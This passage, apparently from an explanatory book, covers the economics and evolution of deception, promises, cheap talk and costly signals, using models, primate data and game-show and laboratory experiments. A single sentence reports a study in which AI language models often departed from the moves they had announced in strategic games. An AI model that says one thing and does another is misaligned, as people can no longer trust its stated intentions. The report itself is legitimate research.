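Deceiving lowers a tactical deceiver's payoff by *d*, whether or not it works. If *x*<sub>C</sub>, *x*<sub>T</sub> and *x*<sub>H</sub> are the shares of cooperators, tactical deceivers and honest defectors in the population, the average payoffs per round are as follows.

| Strategy | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator | (*b* − *c*)*x*<sub>C</sub> − *cf* *x*<sub>T</sub> − *cs* *x*<sub>H</sub> |
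| Tactical deceiver | *bf* *x*<sub>C</sub> − *d* |
| Honest defector | *bs* *x*<sub>C</sub> |

In a population of cooperators, each averages *b* − *c*. A rare deceiver among them averages *bf* − *d*, so deceivers invade when:

*bf* − *d* > *b* − *c*

McNally and Jackson used a benefit of 1.5, a cost of 0.5 and an error rate *s* of 0.2. If we also assume that deceiving costs 0.1, a deceiver must get help in more than 1.1/1.5, or 73 percent, of his encounters to beat the cooperators' average of 1. Cooperators sometimes help a detected deceiver by mistake, so he needs to escape detection only a little more than two thirds of the time. If he escapes 80 percent of the time, he averages 1.16 and his type spreads. If he escapes half the time, he averages 0.8 and his type dies out. An honest defector would average 0.3 in the same population, so deceivers can spread among cooperators even when honest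 defectors cannot.

The threshold depends heavily on the costs of deceiving and cooperating. If deceiving costs 0.3 instead of 0.1, a deceiver has to escape detection 83 percent of the time. If deceiving costs as much as cooperating, he gains nothing even if he is never detected. But if cooperating costs 1 instead of 0.5 and deceiving still costs 0.1, he needs to escape detection only 25 percent of the time. McNally and Jackson therefore predict more deception where cooperating costs more.

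### Why cooperation collapses, and when it does not

Deceivers who invade successfully deplete the cooperators they exploit. As they spread, they meet fewer cooperators and more deceivers, from whom they gain nothing, while concealment still lowers their payoff. If they have an 80 percent chance of escaping detection, they start doing worse than honest defectors when cooperators fall to about 10 percent of the population. In a population of deceivers alone, each averages a payoff of −0.1, while an honest defector gets 0. Honest defectors therefore take over, and by then conditional cooperators are too rare to recover.

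On this account, deception is only a passing stage between cooperation and open defection. Yet deception is common among people, so McNally and Jackson asked what could sustain it. They suggest that cooperators get better at spotting deceivers as they meet more of them. In the simplest version of their model, a deceiver's chance of escaping detection equals the share of the population who are not deceivers, so a lone deceiver is almost never caught, but almost all are caught when nearly everyone deceives.

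The two types can then coexist. If payoffs are the same as before and deceiving reduces the deceiver's payoff by 0.1, the population settles at half cooperators and half deceivers. Deceivers escape detection half the time and get help in 60 percent of their encounters with cooperators. Both types average 0.35, while an honest defector would average only 0.15, so open defection doesn't spread. The cooperators survive, but they would average 1 without deceivers. If deceiving reduced the payoff by 0.2, about 68 percent of the population would cooperate. If it reduced the payoff by less than 0.05, no stable mixture would exist and the population would end in open defection.

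McNally and Jackson's model relies heavily on the assumption that experience improves detection. This is plausible for robbery, which the victim notices, but less so for cheating that stays hidden, because victims can't learn from a defection they never discover. New deceivers may also use tricks their victims haven't seen before. McNally and Jackson leave the arms race between subtler deception and better detection to later models.

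### Deception in 24 primate species

If cooperation creates opportunities for deceit, species that cooperate in more ways should deceive more often. McNally and Jackson tested this with records from 24 primate species: three prosimians (lemurs and their relatives), seven New World monkeys, ten Old World monkeys and four apes. Most records of deception came from a catalogue that Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten compiled in 1990 by asking primate researchers what they had seen. An act counted as deception if an animal used part of its normal behaviour in a way that another animal was likely to misread, to the first animal's advantage.

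The researchers gave each species one point for each of three kinds of cooperation: forming coalitions, sharing food and helping to care for others' young. They related this score to the logarithm of one plus the deception count. Their analysis allowed for how closely the species are related, the number of papers published on each, and the size of the neocortex (the outer part of the brain) relative to the rest of the brain.

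| Records included | Effect of each extra form of cooperation | Standard error | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-ranging animals only | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.010 |
| Free-ranging and captive animals | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.005 |

If the logarithms are natural, the number of reports plus one is roughly two to two and a half times as high for each additional form of cooperation. Using absolute instead of relative neocortex size hardly changed the results. Neither measure had a significant effect of its own, although earlier work had linked brain size to deception. With so few species, the estimates for the brain were imprecise, so an effect could still exist.

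McNally and Jackson acknowledge that the data are weak. Nearly all the reports are anecdotes, and the observers decided for themselves what counted as deception. Observers may be more likely to see deception in species with busy social lives, and adjusting for the number of published papers removes only part of that bias. The cooperation score is also crude, since a species that shares food occasionally gets the same point as one that shares it every day.

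The test also doesn't fully match the model. In the model, deceivers exploit partners who help only those they take for cooperators, but the catalogue also includes other kinds of deception, such as hiding a mating from a rival. Caring for others' young often means caring for relatives, which need not depend on judging anyone's intentions. The correlation between cooperation and deceit fits the model, but it would also fit several other explanations, such as that animals in complicated societies have more occasion for both.

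### Subtle cheats and false feelings

The cheats described so far return nothing, which Trivers called gross cheating in his 1971 paper. He thought subtle cheating, in which the cheat returns something but less than he should, was a more difficult problem.

Suppose two friends exchange favours in which the giver loses 1 and the receiver gains 3, so that each ends up with a gain of 2 if both play fair. A gross cheat's partner soon stops dealing with him. A subtle cheat returns half a favour, losing 0.5 and giving his partner 1.5, so he ends up with 2.5 and she with 0.5. She may suspect that he is taking advantage of her, but leaving him would lose her the 0.5, so she does better to leave only if she can find a fairer partner. Subtle cheating is also hard to tell from bad luck, because a friend who returns half a favour may have been unable to give more.

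Trivers thought that many human emotions evolved to manage this problem. Gratitude prompts people to repay favours, and guilt prompts them to make amends after cheating. Indignation drives them to confront a cheat even when a single favour is hardly worth a quarrel. Trivers also expected natural selection to make people better at noticing subtle cheats, so Time's *Why You Do What You Do* slightly oversimplified the theory when it said that overt cheats lose in the long run and subtle ones who pretend to cooperate win.

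Once people respond to these emotions, others can gain by faking them. Trivers observed that fake generosity can win real friendship, and that fake guilt can persuade a wronged friend that the cheating is over when it is about to resume. A person can also pretend to be indignant about an offence that never happened, in the hope of compensation.

Punishment has a similar weakness. In *The problem of opportunity*, Goodman (2023) distinguishes free-riding, a behavior, from free riders, a type of person. In his first model, strong reciprocity (cooperating, and punishing those who don't) removes overt free riders from the population. But removing them leaves behind anyone who usually cooperates and cheats only when it seems safe, and whose good record makes him harder to suspect.

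### Deceiving oneself

Trivers later proposed that the best liars believe their own lies. As McNally and Jackson describe the theory, deliberate deception takes mental effort because a liar must keep both the truth and the false story in mind, and the strain can show, for instance as nervousness. Someone who believes his own story avoids this strain. He may also be punished less if he is found out, since people forgive ignorance more readily than fraud.

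The psychologist Robert Kurzban questioned what "self-deception" could mean. He argued that a mind has many parts that can hold conflicting information, so a false belief in one part need not involve a self that deceives itself. The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen suggested that self-deception is a by-product of other features of the mind and did not evolve to fool other people. The theory that it did also requires listeners to be fairly good at noticing the signs of a lie, because otherwise liars would gain little by suppressing them. McNally and Jackson add that deception does not require any belief about its effects, so an animal that deceives without meaning to has not necessarily deceived itself.

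Someone who deceives himself about his intentions may not be deceiving anyone else. A man who is wrong about whether he paid last time can still plan to cheat a taxi driver tonight. But if he sincerely believes, as he gets into the taxi, that he will pay, he may honestly intend to do so and change his mind only when he sees the cash box. The driver could read his mind perfectly at the kerb and find nothing wrong. To protect herself, she would need to know how well his intentions hold up under temptation, and he may not know that either.

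### When preferences and deceit evolve together

Myagkov and Orbell note in *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* that people looking for cooperative partners have reason both to convince others that they will cooperate and to see through others who try to convince them. But most models fix in advance how well individuals can read one another. Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, let this ability evolve along with preferences.

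In this model, each individual has preferences, which need not match what helps him reproduce, and a level of cleverness, which takes resources to maintain. Individuals meet in random pairs, and the cleverer one has some chance of deceiving the other. If he succeeds, he sees her preferences and can make her believe anything about what he will do. If he fails, or if they are equally clever, both see each other's preferences, and each makes the best choice given the other's choice.

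In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is the only outcome that can be stable. If a population is stuck in anything worse, mutants can invade through a version of the "secret handshake", recognizing each other by their unusual preferences and cooperating among themselves. But cooperation is stable only if deception is costly enough. For each level of cleverness above the lowest, Heller and Mohlin divide the added cost of being that clever by the chance of deceiving someone at the lowest level. The smallest result is the effective cost of deception, and cooperation is stable if the extra gain from defecting against a cooperator is below it.

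When a favour costs 1 and brings 3, defecting against a cooperator gains 1 more than cooperating. Suppose there is only one higher level of cleverness, which deceives simple partners half the time. If that level costs 0.6, its effective cost is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, which is more than the gain, so cooperation is stable. At a cost of 0.4, the effective cost falls to 0.8 and clever deceivers invade. In the stable case everyone has the lowest level of cleverness, because being cleverer is no use when everyone cooperates. They keep out cheats by defecting against anyone whose preferences they can see are different.

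These deceivers are harder to keep out than McNally and Jackson's because they know whether their deception has worked and cooperate if it has not. A robber who senses that the driver is on her guard can likewise pay his fare and try again with someone else. With the earlier costs of 0.5 for cooperating and 0.1 for deceiving, a deceiver profits in Heller and Mohlin's model if he succeeds more than one time in five, compared with two times in three in McNally and Jackson's.

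If deception takes too little effort, the population never reaches a stable state. Heller and Mohlin conjecture that it would cycle between periods when nearly everyone is simple and cooperates, and periods when clever and simple individuals coexist and do worse. They assume that a good deceiver is equally good at detecting deceit. This simplifies the mathematics, but in reality a skilled liar could be bad at spotting other people's lies.

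Their most discouraging result comes when they drop the assumption that undeceived players see each other's preferences perfectly. If there is any chance that they fail to, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is no longer stable, however much deception costs. In the previous section's model, established cooperators held out with 60 percent accuracy, but they faced only one kind of invader, who always defected. Heller and Mohlin's cooperators must withstand mutants with every possible set of preferences, in every way that behaviour might settle after the mutants arrive. Few real populations face such a severe test, and Heller and Mohlin suggest using a weaker definition of stability or following how populations change over time. A population can fail their test and still cooperate for long periods, as Wiseman and Yilankaya's handshakers sometimes did.

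## Promises and other free messages

The stranger at the kerb can simply tell the driver, without any secret gesture, that he will pay and won't harm her. Economists call this cheap talk, because the message takes no money or effort to send and binds nobody. A promise, unlike two raised fingers, addresses exactly what she wants to know, but in the simplest theory it is no better as evidence than the gesture.

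### Why the robber promises too

Suppose the driver stops only for people who promise to behave. As with the raised fingers, robbers have even more to gain from this rule than honest people do, so they promise too. If 40 of every 100 people who hail her are honest, so are 40 of every 100 who promise, and she still has no reason to stop.

More generally, let *p* again be the share of honest people, and suppose that honest people promise with chance *u* and robbers with chance *v*. The chance that someone who promises is honest is:

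*pu* / [*pu* + (1 − *p*)*v*]

This is higher than *p* only if robbers promise less often than honest people do. But once a promise is enough to get a ride, a robber who keeps quiet gives up 4. So everyone promises, and the formula gives *p* again. Turmunkh (2017), in *Ambiguity in Social Dilemmas*, notes that in most social dilemmas, too, talk conveys no information if lying carries no penalty and interests diverge too far.

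Talk works well when both people want the same thing. Suppose the driver has agreed to collect a regular customer from the station. If the customer phones to say he is at the north exit, she can believe him, because a lie would only leave him waiting.

Many cases lie in between. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed them in 1982 with a model in which one person knows something and another acts on what he tells her. A call to a taxi dispatcher illustrates the model. The caller knows how urgent his journey is on a scale from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely. The dispatcher wants to give him the priority that matches his urgency, but he wants 10 points more. She cannot trust an exact number, because he would inflate it. He can still tell her truthfully whether his urgency is above or below 30. She then treats callers in the lower group as a 15 and callers in the upper group as a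 65, the average of each, which is her best choice if the harm from a mistake grows with its square. A caller at exactly 30 wants to be treated as a 40, which is 25 points from either, so he has no preference between them. Callers below 30 prefer the lower treatment and callers above 30 prefer the higher one, so no caller gains by lying.

No finer division would keep callers honest. If they wanted 25 extra points or more, even this division would fail and the dispatcher would learn nothing from them. The robber's interests are even further from the driver's, since he wants her to stop when she would most want to drive on.

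Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that a promise can be uninformative even when both players would gain by keeping their word. In his example, two players each choose between a joint venture and a safe option. They get 9 each if both join and 7 each if both play safe. If only one joins, he gets 0 and the other gets 8. A player who intends to play safe still wants his partner to join, because he then gets 8 instead of 7. He would therefore promise to join whatever he intended, so his promise is no evidence that he will.

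Joseph Farrell, in a 1996 survey with Matthew Rabin, accepted the force of Aumann's argument but suspected that talk would still help. A player who promises to join and expects his partner to believe him does best by keeping the promise, since joining then brings 9 and playing safe only 8. Farrell called such a message self-committing. Aumann is right that the promise is worthless if the speaker had already decided to play safe, but if he is still undecided, the promise can settle what both players do.

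Farrell's reply does not help the driver. Once she believes a robber's promise, he gets 4 by breaking it and 1 by keeping it. The exchange of favours has the same problem, because a player who breaks a believed promise gets 3 instead of 2. A promise could help in these cases only if making it changed what the speaker wanted to do, or if some people found it hard to make false promises.

### Promises in the laboratory

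Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, had students in California play a trust game once, for money. Player A could stay out, which gave both players $5. If A went in, player B could either take $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that paid A $12 unless it came up 1. Rolling gave A $10 on average. The die could also help hide a selfish choice, because if A received nothing, A could not tell whether B had refused to roll or had rolled a 1.

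In some sessions B could first write A a message in his own words. Other sessions raised the payment for staying out to $7 each, which made trusting B less attractive.

| Sessions | A went in | B chose to roll | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 for staying out, no messages | 56% | 44% | 20% |
| $5 for staying out, messages from B | 74% | 67% | 50% |
| $7 for staying out, no messages | 23% | 25% | 8% |
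| $7 for staying out, messages from B | 47% | 49% | 31% |

Messages from B, the player who could cheat, raised trust and trustworthiness in both versions. Messages from A did not make Bs more trustworthy, since 39 percent of Bs rolled after receiving them, compared with 44 percent without any messages.

Charness and Dufwenberg then separated messages that contained a promise or a statement of intent from the rest. Over both versions, 79 percent of the Bs who promised chose to roll, compared with 33 percent of those who did not. The As seem to have noticed the difference, since 79 percent went in after a promise, compared with 37 percent without one.

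By the driver's acceptance rule, an A who cares only about money should give up a sure $7 if the chance that B will roll is above 70 percent. In those sessions, 20 of the 24 Bs who promised chose to roll, compared with 4 of the 25 who made no promise. Going in was worth about $8.30 on average after a promise and $1.60 without one, so the promise was a good guide to what A should do. When staying out paid $5, the rates of rolling were much closer, at 75 percent with a promise and 56 percent without, and A did well to go in either way.

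Some of this gap could come from sorting, because people who already mean to roll may be more willing to promise to. But sorting alone cannot explain why the overall share who rolled went up by more than 20 percentage points when B could write, so the messages must have changed what some people did.

One possible reason is that people behave better when a researcher can see their choices. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* repeated the experiment with a double-blind procedure to remove this pressure, and its results were statistically indistinguishable from the originals. The wording of the message matters more. In *Broken Promises*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2008) replaced the free-form messages with a bare promise that B could either send or withhold, and players behaved much as they did with no messages at all. People may feel less bound by a ready-made promise than by one they put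 in their own words.

### Guilt or a dislike of breaking one's word

Charness and Dufwenberg explain their results by guilt aversion, the idea that people feel guilty when they give others less than those others expected. Let *t* be the chance of rolling that B believes A expects of him, and let *g* be his sensitivity to guilt. Since rolling is worth $10 to A, refusing lets her down by 10*t*. Refusing is then worth 14 − 10*gt* to him, and he rolls if this is less than 10, which means:

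*gt* > 0.4

If *g* is 0.7, for example, B rolls only when he thinks A puts the chance above 57 percent. In the $5 sessions, Bs guessed on average that As put the chance at 46 percent without messages and 64 percent with them. So a promise could change B's choice by raising what he thinks A expects, even if he has no objection to lying.

In all five versions of the experiment, Bs who rolled thought that As expected more of them, compared with Bs who refused to roll. Guilt aversion predicts this, but a B who already means to roll may assume that others can foresee that choice.

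Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated the effect of a promise from the effect of the expectation it creates. In his experiment, 192 students in Jena exchanged short messages in pairs before they knew which of the two would choose between keeping €14 and rolling the die. After the roles were assigned, Vanberg moved half of the recipients to a different chooser. The choosers knew about the switch and could read their new recipient's earlier conversation. The recipients did not know whether they had been moved, so those who had received a promise expected just as much whether or not they still had the same chooser.

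Choosers who had promised to roll did so 73 percent of the time for the person they had promised, but only 54 percent of the time for a new recipient who had received a promise from somebody else. They thought both kinds of recipient had similar expectations of them, rating these on average at 0.80 and 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. If they had cared only about not disappointing people, the two rates of rolling should have been close. Someone else's promise hardly mattered, since choosers rolled 52 percent of the time for new recipients who had received none.

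Choosers who stayed with their partner without having promised anything rolled only 52 percent of the time, which is evidence against the idea that talking creates a bond even without a promise. But there were just 75 such cases, and people who avoid making promises may differ from those who make them.

Vanberg concludes that people dislike breaking their own word. But expectations may also matter, because choosers' beliefs about what their recipients expected still predicted their choices after he allowed for promises. Charness and Dufwenberg's later experiment mainly supported guilt about disappointing expectations, with some support for a dislike of lying. Both motives most likely affect behavior. Vanberg points out that people may feel guilty in either case, and that the disagreement is about what causes the guilt.

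The driver would need different precautions for the two motives. If a passenger hates to disappoint people, she benefits from showing him that she trusts him. If he hates to break his word, she needs him to promise her personally, because a promise he made to the dispatcher may not protect her.

### Split or steal

A student who breaks a promise in these experiments gains a few dollars or euros, but contestants on the British television show *Golden Balls* could gain thousands of pounds. At the end of each episode, two finalists talked briefly, free to promise whatever they liked, and then secretly chose whether to split or steal a jackpot. If both chose to split, each got half. If only one chose to steal, that person took everything, and if both did, neither got anything. Stealing therefore never paid less than splitting, and it paid twice as much against someone who split.

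van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler (2012), in *Split or Steal?*, studied 287 of these finals, which had an average jackpot of £13,416 and a median of £4,300. Overall, 53 percent of finalists chose to split. The rate was 73 percent for jackpots up to £500 and levelled off at around 45 percent for larger ones, so high stakes reduced cooperation but did not eliminate it.

About half of the finalists explicitly promised to split. They were about 31 percentage points more likely to split than those who did not promise, after controlling for characteristics such as age and sex and for the size of the jackpot. A promise was the best predictor of cooperation that the researchers measured. Contestants often lied earlier in the show about the contents of their hidden balls, but those lies did not predict who would steal. Contestants apparently regarded them as part of the game, like bluffing in poker,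 but many hesitated to break a direct promise.

Van den Assem and colleagues did not count remarks such as "you can trust me" as promises. In *Malleable Lies*, Turmunkh, van den Assem and van Dolder (2019) examined these evasive statements more closely, separating explicit statements from implicit ones, and unconditional statements from those that depended on what the other player would do. A contestant who says "I came here to split" and then steals can claim that he never lied, and so can one who offered to split only if his opponent did. Contestants who made implicit or conditional statements were less likely to cooperate, which suggests that an explicit, unconditional promise is a better sign of cooperation than an evasive one.

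Promises also seem to be more informative when people volunteer them. Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven (2010), in *Promises and cooperation*, examined another game show with a high-stakes prisoner's dilemma. The 40 percent of players who volunteered a promise were 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate than those who did not. Promises that players made in answer to the presenter's question did not predict whether they would cooperate. If the driver asks a stranger whether he means to pay, she should expect both honest people and robbers to say yes.

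Finalists on *Golden Balls* were about 8 percentage points less likely to split the jackpot when their opponent had promised to split, although this result was only marginally significant. Van den Assem and colleagues think contestants probably could not, or did not, predict what their opponents would do. But a selfish contestant who believed the promise would have had good reason to steal, because stealing from an opponent who split won the whole jackpot. In Charness and Dufwenberg's game, A gained by trusting a reliable partner, as the driver does, and a promise made A much more likely to trust.

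### If some people dislike lying

We can use the driver's payoffs to see what happens when only some people mind lying. Suppose again that 40 of every 100 people who hail her are honest and 60 are robbers, but 30 of the robbers cannot bring themselves to make a false promise or break one.

In the first case, all the robbers have decided to rob her before they speak. The 30 with scruples keep quiet, so she hears promises from 40 honest people and 30 liars. A promise raises the chance that someone is honest from 40 to 57 percent. She stops for everyone who promises, so she makes 120 from the honest passengers and loses 90 to the liars, for a net gain of 30. Without promises, she would have driven past everyone.

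She does better if the scrupulous robbers are still undecided, because each would rather promise and pay, which is worth 1 to him, than stay silent and walk home. Everyone now promises, so promises no longer help her tell people apart, but 70 of her 100 passengers behave and she makes 120.

In both cases, the 30 robbers with no scruples gain the most. Each gets 4 from a driver who would otherwise not have stopped, compared with 2 for an honest passenger and at most 1 for a scrupulous robber. They exploit the trust that other people's honesty creates, much as falsebeards exploit the beard. If their success attracts imitators, the promise loses its value. In the first case, once more than 40 of the 60 robbers are willing to lie, most of the people who promise are liars and the driver stops for nobody.

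How many people are willing to lie depends heavily on the setting. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2016), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, pooled experiments in which people roll a die in private and are paid according to the number they report, and concluded that people want both to be honest and to look honest. But in an experiment by Kingsuwankul, Tergiman and Villeval (2026), in *Promise-Keeping and the Internal Judge*, misreporting reached 90 percent. An adviser privately saw three cards, each with an even chance of showing a star, and was instructed to tell an investor how many stars there actually were. The investment succeeded if a card drawn at random from the three had a star. The adviser earned 230 tokens if the investor invested and 30 otherwise.

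Far more advisers told the truth when they had first sworn on their honour to do so. Those who lied anyway avoided claims that the draw could expose. If an adviser with one star claims three, a blank card proves that he lied, but if he claims two, he can blame bad luck. Oath-breakers preferred the deniable lie even when the researchers could not trace it to them, so they seem to have been protecting their opinion of themselves. This resembles the evasiveness on *Golden Balls*, and it gives the driver another reason to prefer a plain statement to a vague one. The oath worked even though it was compulsory, whereas promises prompted by the presenter on the other game show were worthless, perhaps because swearing on one's honour feels more serious than answering a presenter.

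In other settings people lie readily, and not always to their benefit. In a signalling game from 2025, one player announced a move and could then make a different one. Players who kept to their announcements finished faster and earned more points, but most players lied. The game awards points for being one step ahead of the other player, so players may have seen a false announcement as fair play. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Agents Lie* that AI language models departed from their announced moves in 0 to 98.6 percent of cases, depending on the model and the game. Some of these departures did no harm, because the model announced a selfish move and then cooperated.

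If liars gain most from talk, we might expect them to take over. In *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system*, Song, Shen and colleagues (2026) simulated populations in which each player sends a cooperative signal or stays silent, then decides whether to help the other player. Some players help only those who signal, and others signal but never help. Players tend to copy neighbours who earn more, and occasionally try a strategy at random.

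Cooperation can last when each player deals with about four fixed neighbours, because cooperators form clusters and deal mainly with one another. It is most common when about one in a thousand strategy changes is random, which helps break up groups of defectors. When everyone deals with everyone else, cooperation dies out unless some strategy changes are random, and even then it barely recovers. Talk therefore helps cooperators who already have some other way of staying together.

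These simulations also made cooperation fairly easy. In the main ones, a favour was worth at least 4.3 times what the giver gave up, compared with three times in the earlier examples. The situation of a driver who picks up strangers from all over a city is closer to the population in which everyone meets everyone, where free signals could not keep cooperation going.

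## When a costly signal tells honest from dishonest

Promises don't keep out the least scrupulous robbers, who lose nothing by making false ones. The driver might do better to ignore words and respond only to signals that a robber would lose too much by faking. Economists and biologists have worked out the conditions under which this succeeds, and they are hard for a stranger who wants a single ride to meet.

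### The two conditions

Economists call a signal separating when honest types find it worth sending and dishonest types do not. This requires that:

- an honest type gains more from being believed than the signal costs him, and
- a dishonest type gains less from being believed than the signal costs him.

If *B* is the gain from being believed and *k* is the cost of the signal, with H for honest and D for dishonest, the conditions are:

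*k*<sub>H</sub> < *B*<sub>H</sub> and *k*<sub>D</sub> > *B*<sub>D</sub>

The economist Michael Spence set out this logic in 1973, using education as his example. Employers can see whether an applicant has a degree, but not how able he is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that being considered able raises a worker's career earnings by 20, and that an able worker would value the effort of getting a degree at 10, and a less able one at 30. Only able workers will study for it. Employers can then rely on the degree as evidence of ability, even if the course teaches nothing useful.

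The conditions make separation possible but do not guarantee it. The textbook chapter *Signalling* describes a pooling equilibrium, a stable outcome in which both types behave alike. Employers believe that a graduate is no more likely than anyone else to be capable, so nobody studies. If employers instead believe that every graduate is capable, capable workers have a reason to study and the pooling breaks down. A signal therefore works only if the people who see it know, or at least assume, that a dishonest type would not find it worth sending.

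### When some robbers can afford the signal

Some robbers will find a given signal cheaper than others do, so a signal may keep out most of them and still let a few through. The driver can tolerate a certain number. Suppose every honest person sends the signal and a fraction *v* of robbers do too. Let *p* again be the share of honest people, G her gain from an honest passenger and L her loss to a robber. Stopping for people who send the signal pays when:

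*v* < *p*G / [(1 − *p*)L]

| Share of honest people | Robbers who can send the signal before she should ignore it (loss of 3) | The same, if she puts her loss at 297 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | All of them | 1.5% |
| 40% | 67% | 0.67% |
| 20% | 25% | 0.25% |
| 10% | 11% | 0.11% |

A signal has to deter just over a third of robbers when 40 percent of people are honest, but almost nine in ten when only 10 percent are. A mediocre signal is therefore useless to the driver in the most dangerous districts, where she most needs one.

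Partial separation can arise even when the signal costs every robber the same. Suppose it costs a robber 1 and an honest person 0.2, and 40 of every 100 people are honest. If no robbers sent it, the driver would stop for everyone who did, and a robber could gain 3 by sending it too. If all 60 robbers sent it, she would stop for nobody and each robber would lose 1. In equilibrium, 40 robbers send the signal, so half the senders are honest and the driver neither gains nor loses on average by stopping. She stops for one in four senders. A robber who sends the signal then averages 4 × ¼ − 1 = 0, the same as if he had not sent it, while an honest person averages 0.3.

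A richer prize does not lead more robbers to send the signal. If robbing the driver brought 8 instead of 4, the number of robbers sending it would still be 40, and she would stop one time in eight. But if her loss doubled to 6, only 20 robbers could send it before she began ignoring it. *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013) reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which the targets of mimicry choose how hard to look for mimics. The amount of mimicry depends on how much the targets care about catching mimics, not on what the mimics want. If detection is moderately accurate, mimicry may be quite rare even when the stakes are as high as genocide.

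Biologists call such mixtures hybrid equilibria. *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories* examines them in the Sir Philip Sidney game, in which a child can signal that it is in need. The child is always honest only if the signal is fairly costly. In computer simulations, partly honest signalling with less costly signals evolved far more readily than complete honesty.

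### Why intent is harder to signal than strength or wealth

A man can show that he is strong by lifting a heavy stone, because a weak man cannot lift it. He can show that he is rich by giving away a hundred pounds, because a poor man would miss the money more. In both cases the hidden quality makes the signal easier to send. An honest intention rarely does this, since a robber can put on a suit or wait in the rain as easily as an honest passenger can. Unlike strength, an intention can also change during the ride.

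If a signal costs both types the same, only a difference in what they gain can separate them. In the driver's case that difference runs the wrong way, because a ride is worth 2 to the honest passenger and 4 to the robber:

| Cost of the signal to either type | Who would pay it to get a ride |
|---|---|
| Below 2 | Both |
| Between 2 and 4 | Only robbers |
| Above 4 | Nobody |

A signal in the middle range is worth the trouble for a robber but not for an honest rider. If the driver saw someone go to that much trouble for one ride, she should conclude that he was a robber and drive on. Robbers would then have no reason to send the signal either.

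A signal is useful for a single ride only if it costs the robber more than 4 and the honest passenger less than 2. A passenger might send such a signal by letting the driver photograph his face, which takes a little privacy from an honest man but makes a robber much easier to catch. The photograph also makes robbery less attractive once the robber is in the cab, so it is partly a commitment, a step that makes later cheating impossible or unprofitable. Passengers and drivers in real cities have found other signals that cost honest people less.

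### The patient robber

An honest passenger can gain more than a robber from being trusted when the driver and the stranger expect to deal with each other again. Suppose that anyone who convinces her of his honesty gets a fixed number of rides, *n*, and that both know the number. An honest passenger gains 2 from each ride, or 2*n* in all. A robber does best to pay for the first *n* − 1 rides, which are worth 1 each to him, and rob her on the last for 4. His total is *n* + 3, whereas robbing her on the first ride would gain him only 4.

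A signal that costs honest and dishonest signalers the same can separate them only if 2*n* > *n* + 3, that is, *n* > 3.

| Number of rides | Honest passenger's gain | Patient robber's gain | Cost that would separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | None |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | None |
| 4 | 8 | 7 | Between 7 and 8 |
| 10 | 20 | 13 | Between 13 and 20 |
| 30 | 60 | 33 | Between 33 and 60 |

The signal has to be considerably more costly because the robber can wait before he strikes. If he always struck on the first ride, he would gain only 4, and over ten rides any cost between 4 and 20 would keep him out. With waiting possible, the honest passenger must give up more than half of what the rides are worth to him, however many there are.

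The driver may not need the signal by then. Over four rides with a patient robber, she gains a total of 9 on the first three and loses 3 on the last, so she would come out 6 ahead even if she knew what he was planning. With stakes this small, an equal-cost signal becomes possible only when she can manage without it. The signal would be valuable if a robbery hurt her more. If she lost 30 in the robbery, the same four rides would leave her 21 worse off, and she would have good reason to insist on a signal that cost between 7 and 8.

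### Gifts as signals of patience

The legal scholar Eric Posner based a theory of social norms on this connection between signals and the future. In his account, a good partner has a low discount rate, meaning that he values later gains nearly as much as immediate ones, so he has more to lose if a relationship ends. He can show this by spending money now, for example on a gift, that only a long relationship will repay. Someone who plans to cheat at the first opportunity would not get his money back.

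Druzin's *Law, Selfishness, and Signals* extends the theory and adds other examples of such signals, including wearing a tie on a hot day and keeping one's lawn green. Druzin imagines a person who can gain $1 by cheating at the end of one day or $100 by cooperating for a week. If that person first does something that costs him $7, his partner can infer that he intends to stay for the week, because a cheat who took the $1 would end up $6 worse off.

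This example leaves out the patient robber, who could also recover his $7 by cooperating for most of the week and cheating at the end. The payment shows that a person can wait, but he may be waiting for a better moment to cheat. Posner's theory therefore works best when cheats are impatient or when nobody knows which meeting will be the last. A gift does have an advantage over simple waste, because the driver receives what the honest passenger gives up.

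Critics have also complained that the theory is hard to test, because almost anything that takes time, money or energy could count as a signal. The theory does not easily explain why a tourist leaves a tip, unseen, in a restaurant she will never visit again. Druzin answers that people evolved to feel bound by norms because those who followed them without calculating were better at showing that they were good partners. This may be true, but it makes the theory harder still to test, because even an unseen act can now count as evidence for it.

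In *Temporal Embeddedness and Signals of Trustworthiness*, Przepiorka and Diekmann turned Posner's idea into a trust game and tested it in Britain, Russia and Switzerland. They knew of only one earlier laboratory experiment with costly signals in a trust game, published by Bolle and Kaehler in 2007. In that experiment, a trustee could give the truster a gift that cost more than a dishonest trustee could gain by exploiting her. Behaviour came fairly close to what the theory predicted.

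In Przepiorka and Diekmann's largest experiment, 172 students and university employees played a trust game in Oxford. If the truster refused to trust the trustee, both got 5 units. If she trusted him and he honoured her trust, both got 10. If he abused it, he got 20 and she lost 10. Short-term trustees played one game with each truster, while long-term trustees played three on average, as long as the truster kept trusting and the trustee kept honouring that trust.

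A short-term trustee thus gained up to 15 units more from being trusted than from being refused, and a long-term trustee 25 more. Before the first game, a trustee could buy a card to send to the truster, at a price from 0 to 20. Only a long-term trustee could profit from a card that cost more than 15. The researchers calculated that without cards a truster should trust only if more than 37.5 percent of trustees were long-term. They ran some sessions with 25 percent long-term trustees and others with 50 percent.

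Long-term trustees spent more on cards, and trusters placed more trust in trustees who had spent more. But the cards did not raise the overall level of trust in the 25 percent sessions, and they lowered it in the 50 percent sessions. The experiments in Russia and Switzerland, which tested only the 25 percent condition, found no increase either.

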